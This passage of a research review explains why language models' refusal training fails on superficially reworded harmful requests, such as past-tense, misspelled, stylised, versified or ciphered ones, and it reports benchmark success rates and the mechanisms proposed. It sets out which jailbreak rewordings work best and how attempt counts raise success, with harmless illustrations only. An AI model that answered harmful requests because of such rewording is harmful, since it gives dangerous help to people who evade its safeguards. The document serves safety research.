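# Why safety training fails on reworded harmful requests, and whether wider training can fix it

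## Background: how models are taught to refuse, and what a surface change is

Developers use refusal training to teach a language model to decline harmful requests, such as a request for help making a weapon. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents and picks up knowledge that could help someone do harm. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply with a request it would refuse if the user asked directly. Some jailbreaks are elaborate, but others just put the request in the past tense, misspell it or translate it. It is puzzling that the simple ones work, since a person who declined the plain request would also decline the reworded one.

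### Tokens and refusal training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed list, usually with tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A program called a tokeniser splits the user's text into tokens and replaces each with its number in the list. Common words tend to have their own token, while rare or misspelt words are split into several. For example, "bread" may be one token, but "br3ad" will probably be several. The model uses the sequence of numbers to compute a probability for every possible next token, one of them is added to the text, and the process repeats. Two requests that look almost identical to a person can therefore reach the model as quite different sequences, and the model treats them alike only if it has learned to.

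A refusal is generated text like any other answer, and developers usually teach it in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect example conversations in which a refusal *y* answers a harmful request *x*, and adjust the model's parameters to make *y* more probable after *x* (formally, to minimise −log *p*(*y* | *x*) over all the examples). Preference training uses comparisons between whole answers. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), drops the scoring model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs of better and worse answers.

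The scores can also discourage refusals. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a reward for harmless prompts that averages two scores, one for helpfulness and one from a language model that checks whether the answer refuses. That language model is instructed to use a scale from 1, a direct answer, to 5, a shutdown in which the answering model refuses even safe requests close to the one it received.

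Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, point out that no training set can include every rewording of every harmful request, so refusal has to generalise from a few examples of each kind of harm. It often does. They cite work in which refusal training in one language carried over to others. The training therefore teaches something broader than a list of forbidden sentences, but it is hard to find out how much broader.

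### Families of surface change

A surface change alters the wording, spelling, tense, style or encoding of a request without changing what the user is asking for. The table shows one example of each kind, using the question "How do I bake bread?"

| Family | What changes | Harmless illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and spelling | Letters, symbols, spacing | "How do I b4ke braed?" |
| Tense and paraphrase | Grammar and choice of words | "How did people bake bread?" |
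| Style | Register or literary form | "Pray, good baker, by what art is a loaf made?" |
| Language | The human language | "Comment fait-on du pain ?" |
| Encoding | The script, through a cipher or code | "Ipx ep J cblf csfbe?" (every letter moved one place along the alphabet) |

The families require different levels of ability from the model. Any chatbot can follow the past-tense question, but a weak model may fail to decode the cipher. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) note in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test from an industry consortium, that a model below some threshold of ability answers an encoded request harmlessly for reasons unrelated to safety. A low rate of harmful answers to encoded requests could therefore reflect either safety or a lack of ability, an ambiguity that doesn't arise with past-tense requests.

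A change of tense is also a borderline case. "How did people bake bread?" is strictly a question about history, but it counts as a surface change because a detailed answer would be just as useful to someone who wants to bake bread now. People can disagree about whether a model should refuse every historical question about a dangerous subject, and those who think it shouldn't will find some of the measured failures less alarming.

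Other jailbreaks add something to the request. An optimised string is a run of tokens, found by automated search, that an attacker attaches to the request. The standard method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the model's own weights to repeatedly find token swaps that make a compliant opening more probable. The result usually looks like gibberish and is fitted to the model used in the search, though some strings also work on other models. The search is slow, and *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports twenty minutes for a single string against a small model on one high-end chip. Multi-turn persuasion starts with innocent questions and escalates over the conversation. Role-play prompts present the request as part of a story.

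Surface changes are weaker than some of these attacks. In the test by Maple and colleagues, role-play and template attacks drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, against 12.0 to 14.9% for encodings and small perturbations. Surface changes are worth studying because they add no argument, pressure or string fitted to the model, so when one works, the refusal depended on the phrasing. They also take no skill, so a user can make one by accident.

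### How researchers run a test

A test needs a list of harmful requests, a rule about attempts, and a judge, which is the model, rule or person that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, supplies 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, on subjects from cybercrime to copyright. An attack method turns each behaviour into test inputs, the model answers them, and a classifier marks each answer. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs that succeed. HarmBench counts any clear attempt at the harmful task as a success, even code that would never run, in order to measure safety training separately from the model's competence.

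*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is smaller, with 100 harmful requests, each matched with a harmless one on the same topic. For instance, a request to plan a fake charity is paired with a request to describe businesses that misused donations. A defence that reacts only to the topic will wrongly refuse the harmless requests as well.

Maple and colleagues add a baseline. They send 264 harmful requests to eight models in plain form, then send transformed versions to the same models, and subtract the plain requests' answer rate from the transformed requests' rate. The baseline matters because safety-trained models sometimes answer undisguised harmful requests (11.08% of the time in this test), and those answers shouldn't be attributed to the attack.

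The number of attempts can change a result more than the choice of attack does. Andriushchenko and Flammarion allowed twenty rewordings per request and counted the request as broken if any of them worked. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so a 5% chance per attempt becomes 64% over twenty. The twenty-attempt rate is a fair measure of what a persistent attacker can get, but it poorly reflects what happens when an ordinary user phrases something oddly once.

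The spread of successes across requests also matters. Suppose a single attempt works 10% of the time on average. If every request has that same 10% chance, twenty attempts will break about 88% of the list. If one request in ten always works and the other nine never do, twenty attempts will break only 10%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, tested 100 malicious requests while varying the randomness with which a model picks its words. The average single-attempt success rate hardly changed except at the highest settings, but the distribution of chances across requests changed a great deal. They conclude that many published comparisons of attack success rates are between different quantities, because the studies differ in the number of attempts, the request lists or the judges.

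Automatic judges are the weakest part of the evaluation. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 300 answers, then compared six automatic judges with the experts' majority vote. A rule that checks for stock refusal phrases agreed with the experts 56% of the time. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, missed 60.9% of the harmful answers. The best judge, a general language model with a suitable prompt, agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time.

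Answers to disguised requests are harder to judge, since they may come back in code or inside a story. When Maple and colleagues checked their chosen set of judging models against human labels, it passed 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. The second rate can't hold across their whole benchmark, because the set would then have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers as unsafe, and it flagged only 18.65% under attack. The human-labelled answers were presumably harder to judge than average. Differences between two conditions scored by the same judge are more reliable than any single percentage, but they can still mislead if the judge errs more often on one kind of attack.

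### Over-refusal

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. Refusing a harmless request, usually one that resembles a harmful one, is called over-refusal. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the standard test for it. It has 250 safe questions of ten types, each of which sounds dangerous in a different way. One type uses words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and another uses violent verbs with harmless objects, as in gutting a fish. The test also has 200 unsafe questions made by minimal edits to the safe ones, such as changing killing a Python process (a running program) to killing a person. Human annotators sort the answers into compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, which includes answers that decline and then help anyway.

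In 2023, Meta's Llama 2, with its original standing instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Röttger and colleagues attributed this to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words. A model that refuses safe questions because they contain alarming words may also answer a harmful request once it is reworded to remove them.

Current models refuse almost none of the safe questions in XSTest, but this is weak evidence that they rarely refuse harmless prompts. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six production models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. They refused 0.4 to 2.8% of XSTest's safe questions, but 15.2 to 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless prompts.

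Jordan also distinguishes three sources of refusals: an input classifier that screens the request before or during the answer, the model's own written refusal, and a filter on the finished output. For Anthropic's Opus 5, the input classifier accounted for half of all refusals across 7,664 test prompts. Anyone who tests a commercial chatbot from outside may therefore attribute refusals to the model's training when they came from a classifier or filter.

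A model can avoid unsafe answers without refusing many harmless prompts. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, refused harmless prompts and how often they answered toxic ones unsafely. They found almost no correlation between the two rates (*r* = −0.032). On one benchmark, Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still answered 11.7% of toxic ones unsafely, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both measures. Twenty-one models are too few to rule out a moderate link. Comparing models also doesn't show what happens when a developer makes one model refuse more, as every remedy for jailbreaks does.

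### Patching, and the question it leaves open

Once an attack becomes known, a developer can collect examples of it, pair them with refusals and train the model again. This kind of patch seems to work against the attack it targets. In 2024, Chao and colleagues tried the most popular template from a jailbreak-sharing website. It succeeded on 90% of requests against Vicuna, an open model, and on none against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they thought it likely that OpenAI had patched it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a similar pattern when they compared older and newer OpenAI models. Optimised strings that worked on 47% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo worked on only 1% against the newer GPT-4o, yet GPT-4o complied with past-tense questions somewhat more often than the older model. Both teams were inferring from outside the company, and an attack can stop working for reasons other than a patch.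 Still, these results are what we would expect if each fix covered little beyond the attack it was made for.

Researchers disagree about whether teaching a model to refuse known phrasings also protects against phrasings that nobody has collected. Some think wider training data will be enough, because a model that has seen enough varied rewordings learns to disregard the wording. Supporters of adversarial training reply that examples gathered in advance miss some attacks, so training has to search for the inputs that make the current model fail. Sceptics expect training alone to fall short for language, because years of adversarial training left image classifiers open to small, deliberate changes in a picture. Others accept that new attacks will keep getting through, and focus on using safeguards outside the model to quickly block the whole class each one belongs to.

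## How often refusals fail when a request is reworded

Supporters of all four views agree that a model will often answer a harmful request it has refused if the wording changes slightly. How often this happens depends heavily on the change, the model and how researchers count failures. The best-known measurements date from 2024 and cover models that have since been replaced, so they are best read alongside newer tests.

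### The past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion took the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, which cover ten kinds of harm, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each one as a question about the past. They made twenty attempts per request, each worded a little differently, and counted the attack as successful if any one of them worked. They added no role-play and no instruction against refusing, because they wanted to expose a gap in what refusal training teaches rather than build the strongest possible attack. The table gives their results with GPT-4 as the judge, except in the last column, where the judge is Llama-3 70B.

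| Model | Plain request | Past tense | Future tense | Past tense, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% | 47% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% | 51% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% | 41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% | 65% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% | 56% |

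R2D2 is an open model with adversarial training against GCG's optimised strings. That training did not protect it against a change of tense, though R2D2 also refused plain harmful requests less often than the other seven models. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, failed about as often as GPT-4o, but tended to give less specific answers.

Repeated attempts explain only part of the rise, since a single past-tense question already worked for 57% of requests to GPT-4o. If every request had had that same chance of success on each attempt, twenty attempts would have worked for practically all of them. The actual figure was 88%, so the chances were very uneven, with some requests succeeding at once and others failing repeatedly. The success rate often began to level off after about ten attempts. The remaining requests may still succeed with more attempts, because on a different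 list of 50 requests, a hundred attempts were enough to get GPT-4o to comply with every one.

The results vary considerably with the choice of judge. Llama-3 70B counted fewer successes than GPT-4 for every model, and it cut R2D2's rate from 98% to 56%, below both GPT-4o models. A third judge, a rule that looks for stock refusal phrases, put GPT-4o at 73%. That rule also scored 34% of GPT-4o mini's answers to plain requests as harmful, where GPT-4 found 1%, so its rates are not very reliable. All three judges recorded more successes after rewording for all eight models, so the direction of the effect is secure even though the exact rates are uncertain.

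Questions in the future tense also got past refusals much more often than plain requests on every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where they succeeded only 5% of the time. Some of the success of past-tense questions therefore comes from rewriting the request at all, but they succeeded more often than future-tense ones, by 27 percentage points on GPT-4o and 48 on Claude.

Success also varied with the kind of harm. For most models it was nearly complete on malware and hacking, economic harm, fraud, and government decisions, and consistently lower on harassment, disinformation, and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that these last requests contain more conspicuous words, which a model can detect in any tense. This is consistent with Röttger and colleagues' finding that Llama 2 refused safe questions because they contained alarming words. The rewording also worked less well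 on very specific demands, such as a poem glorifying a particular event, and best on requests for general know-how. A likely reason is that a question about the past is an awkward way to ask for a new poem, whereas an account of how people once did something contains the method.

### Random typing errors

Typing errors give a model no reason to treat a request differently, whereas one could argue that a past-tense question gives it some reason, because the question may be about history. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested 17 open models on 450 requests from SORRY-Bench, a collection that covers 45 kinds of unwanted behaviour. For each request, a program produced 25 random variants without any feedback from the model.

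They compared six types of change. Three inserted a block of random characters before the request, after it, or somewhere inside it. The other three replaced, added or deleted single characters throughout the request. Each change involved a number of characters equal to 5% of the request's length. They set the models to pick the most probable next token every time, so a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt and any difference must come from the altered characters.

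Each request had 25 answers, so one mistake by the judge was enough to create a false success. Three of the researchers therefore labelled 1,220 sets of answers by hand and used the labels to choose how many positive verdicts each type of change needed before a refusal counted as having failed. The table shows the gains, in percentage points, for five models whose developers had given them safety training.

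| Model | Unaltered request | Inserted block (average) | Characters replaced | Characters added | Characters deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.1% | +4.6 | +13.6 | +12.4 | +14.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6% | +1.8 | +10.2 | +9.6 | +16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | +3.8 | +5.3 | +4.2 | +11.6 |
| Phi 3 Small | 16.7% | +6.8 | +19.6 | +19.8 | +21.3 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 46.7% | +9.8 | +21.6 | +16.0 | +19.8 |

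The most effective type of change raised the attack success rate by about 12 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model, and scattered changes worked better than inserted blocks on all five models. When Vega and colleagues increased the share of altered characters to 7.5% and then 10%, scattered changes tended to become more effective, while longer blocks made almost no difference. Adding noise next to the request seems to matter much less than altering its words. A standing instruction to be safe lowered the success rates but didn't eliminate the effect. With that instruction in place, Llama 3 8B answered 9.1% of unaltered requests, and deletions raised that rate by 10.7 points.

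GPT-4o, tested in November 2024, did better than most of the open models. Deletions raised its compliance rate by 9.3 points, and no other type of change raised it by more than 5.3. But GPT-4o complied with 34.9% of the unaltered requests, against 1% in the past-tense study. Most of that gap comes from the studies' different lists of requests. SORRY-Bench includes requests for legal advice and political campaign material, which many developers are happy for a model to answer, so an extra success on it may be much less serious than one on JailbreakBench, the list used in the past-tense study.

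A more serious doubt is that repetition alone may cause some of these failures. Chatbots normally choose words with some randomness, so the same question can get a different answer each time. When Vega and colleagues turned on a common level of randomness and repeatedly asked the unaltered questions, the rate at which Llama 3 8B's refusals failed rose from 23.6% to 38.7%. At that setting, replacing characters added nothing, and deleting them added 8.4 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, scattered errors made the attack slightly less effective on average.

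However, this comparison slightly understates the effect of typing errors, because an unaltered request needed only one positive verdict from the judge to count as broken, while a request with scattered errors needed two or three. If one verdict is enough for both, scattered errors add an average of 12.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 4.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. Much of the apparent effect of misspelling comes from asking again, and the size of the remaining effect depends on how far one trusts the judge.

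Random errors also raise success much less than a purposeful attack does. In a method called PAIR, a second language model keeps revising the request in response to the target's answers. PAIR raised success on the three Llama models by 75 to 84 points, compared with 19 to 25 for the best random change by the same measure. Vega and colleagues caution that the percentages don't show how often PAIR gets an answer by softening the request, for instance by turning a demand for an insult into a request for tactful criticism. Misspelling the original request leaves its meaning intact, so the answer tends to be closer to what the attacker wanted.

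### One added character

In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) describe an even smaller change, which they discovered through an error in another experiment. Chat software places a user's message in a template with standing instructions and speaker labels. The template ends where the model's answer should begin. Lin and colleagues added one space to the end of the template and sent 100 harmful requests to a range of open models.

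The effect varied widely by model. Vicuna-7B went from 3% to 100%, the first Llama model from 1% to 92%, and Mistral-7B from 21% to 58%. A larger model, Qwen2-72B, also rose, from 0% to 37%. But Llama 2 stayed at 0%, and Llama 3 8B reached only 3%. A space had no effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-3.5 Turbo, but other single characters raised Claude's rate from 0% to as much as 33% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 19% to as much as 58%.

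These percentages come from a crude measure. Lin and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it lacked phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The first authors checked 80 answers by hand and agreed with the rule on 74, but they also noticed that characters other than the space more often produced gibberish, which the rule would count as harmful. This kind of rule is also less reliable on newer models. On Jordan's 2026 test prompts, a similar check put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while judging models put it at 20.9%, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. The check undercounted Opus 5's refusals, at 7.0% against the judging models' 11.5%, because Opus 5 words its refusals more conversationally.

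An ordinary chatbot user can't edit the template, and Lin and colleagues present the added character as a probe, not a practical attack. But they also found that the correct template is often poorly documented, so a developer running an open model could get it wrong by one space and disable most of the model's refusals without noticing.

### Lists and verse

The studies so far start from a plain request and alter it. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) asked whether the requests in the standard tests are actually plain. Many of them ask for a particular format, such as a list, that has nothing to do with the harm. The MIT team collected 2,134 requests from seven benchmarks, had GPT-4o cut each one down to the phrase that expresses the harmful intent, and sent both versions to 36 models. They used a second model to check that each shortened phrase still followed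 from the original, and inspected 100 examples themselves.

For 32 of the 36 models, the full request succeeded more often than the bare phrase. Mistral's models showed the largest increases, while Llama and Gemma models showed small increases or, in some cases, decreases. One Mistral model refused a bare phrase naming a class of chemical weapons, but complied when the same phrase followed an instruction to create a list. Xiao and colleagues found no significant link between the size of the increase and a model's size or release date.

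Some of the difference may reflect a missing instruction instead of a harmful effect of style. "Create a list of" is a style pattern, but it also supplies the verb. Without it, the model receives a noun phrase and no task, and a harmless definition is a natural reply. Xiao and colleagues partly address this with a separate controlled experiment, in which they attached artificial style patterns to the requests and saw the effect again. The count of 32 models shows that the effect is common, but it does not measure how large the effect is in any one model.

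Verse is a bigger change of style, and the evidence comes from newer models. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models from nine companies, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, on 20 harmful requests written as short poems in English or Italian. Each poem ended in an explicit instruction. The poems drew unsafe answers 62% of the time on average when sent once, with the companies' default safety settings. For some companies' models the rate was above 90%.

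Because twenty poems by people who set out to beat the models could be a lucky selection, Bisconti and colleagues also had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, turn 1,200 standard test prompts into verse. They used the same instructions for every prompt and made no second attempts. These poems still succeeded about 43% of the time. This figure is more useful because each poem has a prose original to compare it with and nobody selected the ones that worked. The size of the increase over prose is less clear, because the paper gives it as up to eighteen times in one place and up to three times in another.

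The 43% figure is probably inflated, for two reasons. The scoring rule counted any willing engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, even if the answer contained no usable instructions. The three judging models were also among the 25 being tested, although their verdicts agreed well with human labels on 600 answers. A poem may also be more than a surface change, since a metaphor can obscure what the user wants. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning drifted slightly, and they discarded the fewer than 1% of poems that no longer matched their original category of harm. Even with a generous allowance for these problems, single attempts in verse succeeded against the leading models of late 2025 far too often to be explained by noise.

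### Which changes newer models resist

Misspellings and simple encodings seem to work less well than they used to, but changes of tense and style still work on some recent models. The best evidence of progress comes from Maple and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, where encodings and small perturbations drew unsafe answers only about one to four percentage points more often than plain requests did. The figure for encodings may be low partly because models couldn't decode some requests, but this is unlikely to explain much of the result for small perturbations, which models can usually still read.

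A November 2026 test appears to contradict this. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent 250 prompts to each of seven open models, fifty from each of five attack families. The "obfuscation" family, which mixes ciphers, altered spelling and foreign languages, drew answers that the judge rated harmful or partly harmful 62.3% of the time, more than any other family.

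| Family of attack | Harmful or partly harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Obfuscation | 62.3% |
| Hypothetical framing | 53.4% |
| Role-play | 14.0% |
| Instructions to ignore the rules | 8.0% |
| Direct request | 7.7% |

Obfuscation worked on every model tested, at rates from 56% to 72%. Llama-3 8B answered none of the direct requests and 64% of the obfuscated ones. But the models are older than the test, and all are small ones from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the models that companies now sell.

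The 62.3% is also uncertain because the judge was Phi-4, itself one of the seven models, and was given only the first 500 characters of each answer. Niloy and Rahaman call the figure provisional, since they haven't yet validated the judge against human labels and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. Most of the successes were answers with heavy caveats or missing detail. Obfuscation still ranks highest when only fully harmful answers are counted, with 25 out of 350 (7.1%), compared with 20 out of 1,400 for the other four families together. It's unclear how much of the difference comes from the disguise, because Niloy and Rahaman don't report using the same fifty requests in each family.

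Their second scoring method is a warning about older studies. It counted an answer as a success unless the answer was very short or contained a listed refusal phrase. By this measure, Llama-3.1 8B looked more than twice as vulnerable as Llama-3 8B, at 40.8% against 16.8%. With Phi-4 as judge, the two were nearly level, at 18.4% and 17.2%. The phrase list had only straight apostrophes, so the method missed at least 49 Llama-3.1 refusals written with curly ones.

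Rewording requests in the past tense has kept working for longer than misspelling them. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI ran its own safety tests on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, with some external safeguards relaxed. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, the Claude models were particularly vulnerable to harmful requests phrased as historical questions. Both refused a direct request to help promote racism, but gave detailed information when asked what tactics people had used in the past. OpenAI (2025) found the two models less robust to jailbreaks overall than its own o3 and o4-mini, although in one scenario they matched o3 after OpenAI accounted for errors by the automatic grader. The reworded racism request is also a borderline case, because it is a question about history.

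Image generators have the same weakness. Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal*, tested three of them on JailbreakBench's requests in May 2026. With up to eight attempts, the past tense alone worked on 41% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, 57% to Google's Gemini Nano Banana Pro, and 71% to Stable Diffusion XL, an older open model. The future tense worked on 20%, 30% and 40%, respectively. An adaptive version of the past-tense attack, which adds more historical detail after each refusal and asks for more harmful content after each success, worked on 56%, 69% and 88%.

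These levels are uncertain because the paper's abstract reports 67%, 83% and 100% for the adaptive version on the same three models, and the detailed results include no rate for plain requests. The order is more reliable, since the past tense worked better than the future tense on all three generators at every number of attempts, as it had on the text models of 2024.

The six production models in Jordan's test, all text models of late 2026, refused between 59.7% and 98.4% of plainly worded harmful prompts, depending on the collection. An unrefused prompt doesn't always lead to a harmful answer, and some collections contain milder requests than others. Still, anyone repeating the 2024 experiments on these models can't assume that plainly worded requests will have the near-zero success rates that made the original results striking.

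## Why a model can still understand a reworded request but no longer refuse it

The four views on the remedy first disagree about what a refusal depends on. If a model refuses because of what a request means, some extra training on unusual phrasings should be enough for it to refuse other phrasings too. But if it refuses because of how a request is worded, each new kind of wording may need its own training examples. A model that answers a past-tense version of a harmful request in useful detail has clearly understood it, so something allowed its understanding, but not its refusal, to carry over to the new wording.

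### Mismatched generalisation

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) give the best-known explanation, which they call mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers an enormous variety of text, while refusal training uses far fewer and more uniform examples. The model therefore learns to read many kinds of input that refusal training never covered, and it answers them as it would anything else. They contrast this with competing objectives, where a prompt sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse, for instance by dictating how the answer must begin. Changing only the surface of a request adds no such instruction, so mismatched generalisation is the more natural explanation when the model then fails to refuse.

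If the hypothesis is right, an attack must use a form of input that the model can read but that its safety examples left out. A model too weak to read that form should be safe from the attack. Wei and colleagues tested this on 32 harmful requests using Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. When both the request and the answer were in Base64, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of requests and Claude v1.3 to 38%, compared with 3% and 0% when the requests were not encoded. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3% of the Base64 requests, and 91% of its replies were off topic or showed that it hadn't understood.

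Another result from the same experiment fits the hypothesis less well. When only the request was in Base64, GPT-4 answered three of the 32 requests (9%), compared with one (3%) in plain text, and Claude answered none. Encoding only the answer also had little effect (6% for GPT-4 and 3% for Claude), so most of the effect required encoding both. One possible reason is that the model has never practised starting a refusal in Base64, which would make the failure partly a problem with writing the answer. Wei and colleagues also had no access to the training data of GPT-4 or Claude, and they call their confirmation of the hypothesis indirect.

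### A test that measures understanding and refusal together

A high attack success rate doesn't show how well the model understood the altered requests. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, measured both attack success and understanding. Their main transformation, *T*, replaces each letter with another according to a fixed table, so the original text can be recovered exactly. Models can't normally read text encoded this way, so the researchers first had to teach them, either by fine-tuning them on coded examples or by putting about 10,000 tokens of examples in the prompt.

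They then measured utility, the share of exam questions the model gets right, on the original text (*U*ₒ) and on the coded text (*U*ₜ). They also measured the harmful rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, for original requests (*A*ₒ) and coded ones (*A*ₜ). The exams were MMLU (general knowledge), ARC-Challenge (school science) and GSM8K (school mathematics), and the harmful requests came from AdvBench, with 100 items from each source. An answer counted as harmful only if two judging models both rated it at least 3 out of 5. If refusal followed meaning as closely as ability does, coding the text should change the harmful rate about as little as it changes the exam scores.

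Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 mini couldn't read the coded text, so it scored zero on every coded exam and gave no harmful answers to coded requests. The table shows the results after fine-tuning, with the figure for original text first and coded text second.

| Model | General knowledge | Science | Mathematics | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 35.0 → 37.0% | 57.3 → 72.3% | 63.3 → 64.3% | 3.7 → 67.7% |
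| Gemma-7B | 36.7 → 28.0% | 78.7 → 65.0% | 54.7 → 55.3% | 18.7 → 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 → 40.0% | 75.0 → 68.3% | 75.0 → 4.7% | 3.7 → 67.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 32.3 → 29.0% | 75.0 → 68.7% | 52.7 → 54.0% | 80.3 → 78.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62.7 → 53.0% | 89.0 → 90.0% | 83.0 → 88.0% | 13.3 → 74.3% |

GPT-4.1 mini kept most of its ability on coded text, but its rate of harmful responses rose from 13.3% to 74.3%. Gemini 3 Flash, given examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, lost at most 7.3 percentage points on any exam, but its rate of harmful responses rose from 2.3% to 43.0%. Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 0% to 12%. Li and colleagues call this pattern alignment–utility asymmetry.

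Two models in the table don't fit this pattern. Qwen2.5-7B lost nearly all its mathematical ability on coded text but still answered two-thirds of the harmful requests. Mistral-7B shows no gap because it already answered 80.3% of harmful requests in plain English, so it had few refusals to lose.

A more important complication is that, in all these runs, a tenth of the teaching material consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers, both in code, so the models had partly learned to comply. Li and colleagues therefore repeated some runs with only harmless examples.

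| Model | Harmful rate on coded requests, 10% harmful examples | Same, harmless examples only | Plain requests, harmless examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B (fine-tuned) | 67.7% | 40.3% | 1.7% |
| Gemma-7B (fine-tuned) | 69.7% | 49.3% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (prompt) | 43.0% | 11% | 1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (prompt) | 12.0% | 28% | 0% |

The gap remains in all four models without harmful examples, so such examples aren't necessary for it. But they account for about three-quarters of Gemini's rate and a good part of Llama's. Claude complied more when the prompt contained no harmful examples, possibly because such examples made it more cautious. Li and colleagues give no spread for the two harmless-only figures from prompting, which may come from single runs. GPT-4.1 mini's 74.3% has no harmless-only figure to compare it with, so it shouldn't be attributed to the code alone.

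### Whether the gap is real

Exam questions and harmful requests are different tasks, so the code might disrupt one more than the other. To check, Li and colleagues rewrote each harmful request as a harmless one with the same structure. For example, a request about trafficking endangered species became one about protecting them. Llama3-8B carried out 91.7% of the harmless requests in plain English and 87.3% in code, and GPT-4.1 mini carried out 99.0% and 98.3%. These results are the best evidence that the models could follow this kind of instruction in code.

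In another experiment, Li and colleagues scattered stray characters through the coded text. At the heaviest level, Llama3-8B got almost every exam question wrong but still gave harmful answers to 36% of the harmful requests. A model can write a relevant essay with only a rough grasp of the instruction, but it needs every detail to do a sum. Exam scores can therefore understate how much a model has understood, which helps explain Qwen's results in mathematics.

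The most informative result is that refusals largely came back when the models had to write out each request in plain English before answering. In the standard setup, Llama3-8B learned to do this for harmless questions, which it then answered in code, but not for harmful requests. Removing the copying step for all requests left its harmful rate in the harmless-only condition about the same, at 41.3%. Requiring the step for all requests lowered that rate to 14.3%, and lowered Gemma-7B's from 49.3% to 20.7%. The requests meant the same thing throughout, so the change is hard to explain if refusal depends on meaning alone.

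Li and colleagues also added refusals to Llama3-8B's training data. Refusals in plain English left the harmful rate on coded requests almost unchanged, at 38.3%. The same refusals written in code cut it to 8.3% without lowering the model's exam scores. The model kept refusing, but only for the form of text in which it had been trained to refuse.

The experiment is somewhat artificial, because the harmless-only lessons taught the model to answer coded text and never refuse it. This created the mismatch that Wei and colleagues had only inferred for commercial models. The results show that existing refusals don't automatically spread to a newly learned form, but not that refusals fail for the same reason on past-tense English, which appears in vast quantities in every model's training data. The effect was also less clear-cut than a single percentage suggests. In one harmless-only run, Llama3-8B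 complied with 41% of the coded harmful requests, clearly refused 10%, and gave unclear answers to the other 49%. In a three-turn test under the same condition, the rate of harmful answers was only 2.7 percentage points higher in code than in plain English.

Some commercial systems didn't show this gap. GPT-5.3 Instant complied with 1% of the coded harmful requests and usually dropped the code to refuse in ordinary English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 returned empty messages marked as refusals. Li and colleagues suspected a filter outside the model and excluded both models, so the commercial results come only from systems that let a coded conversation go ahead.

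### Four accounts of what the refusal is tied to

Mismatched generalisation is the idea that a model can understand harmful requests in more forms than it has learned to refuse. It doesn't explain what determines which forms the model refuses. Four more specific accounts offer possible explanations.

| Account | What a refusal depends on | What should follow for reworded requests |
|---|---|---|
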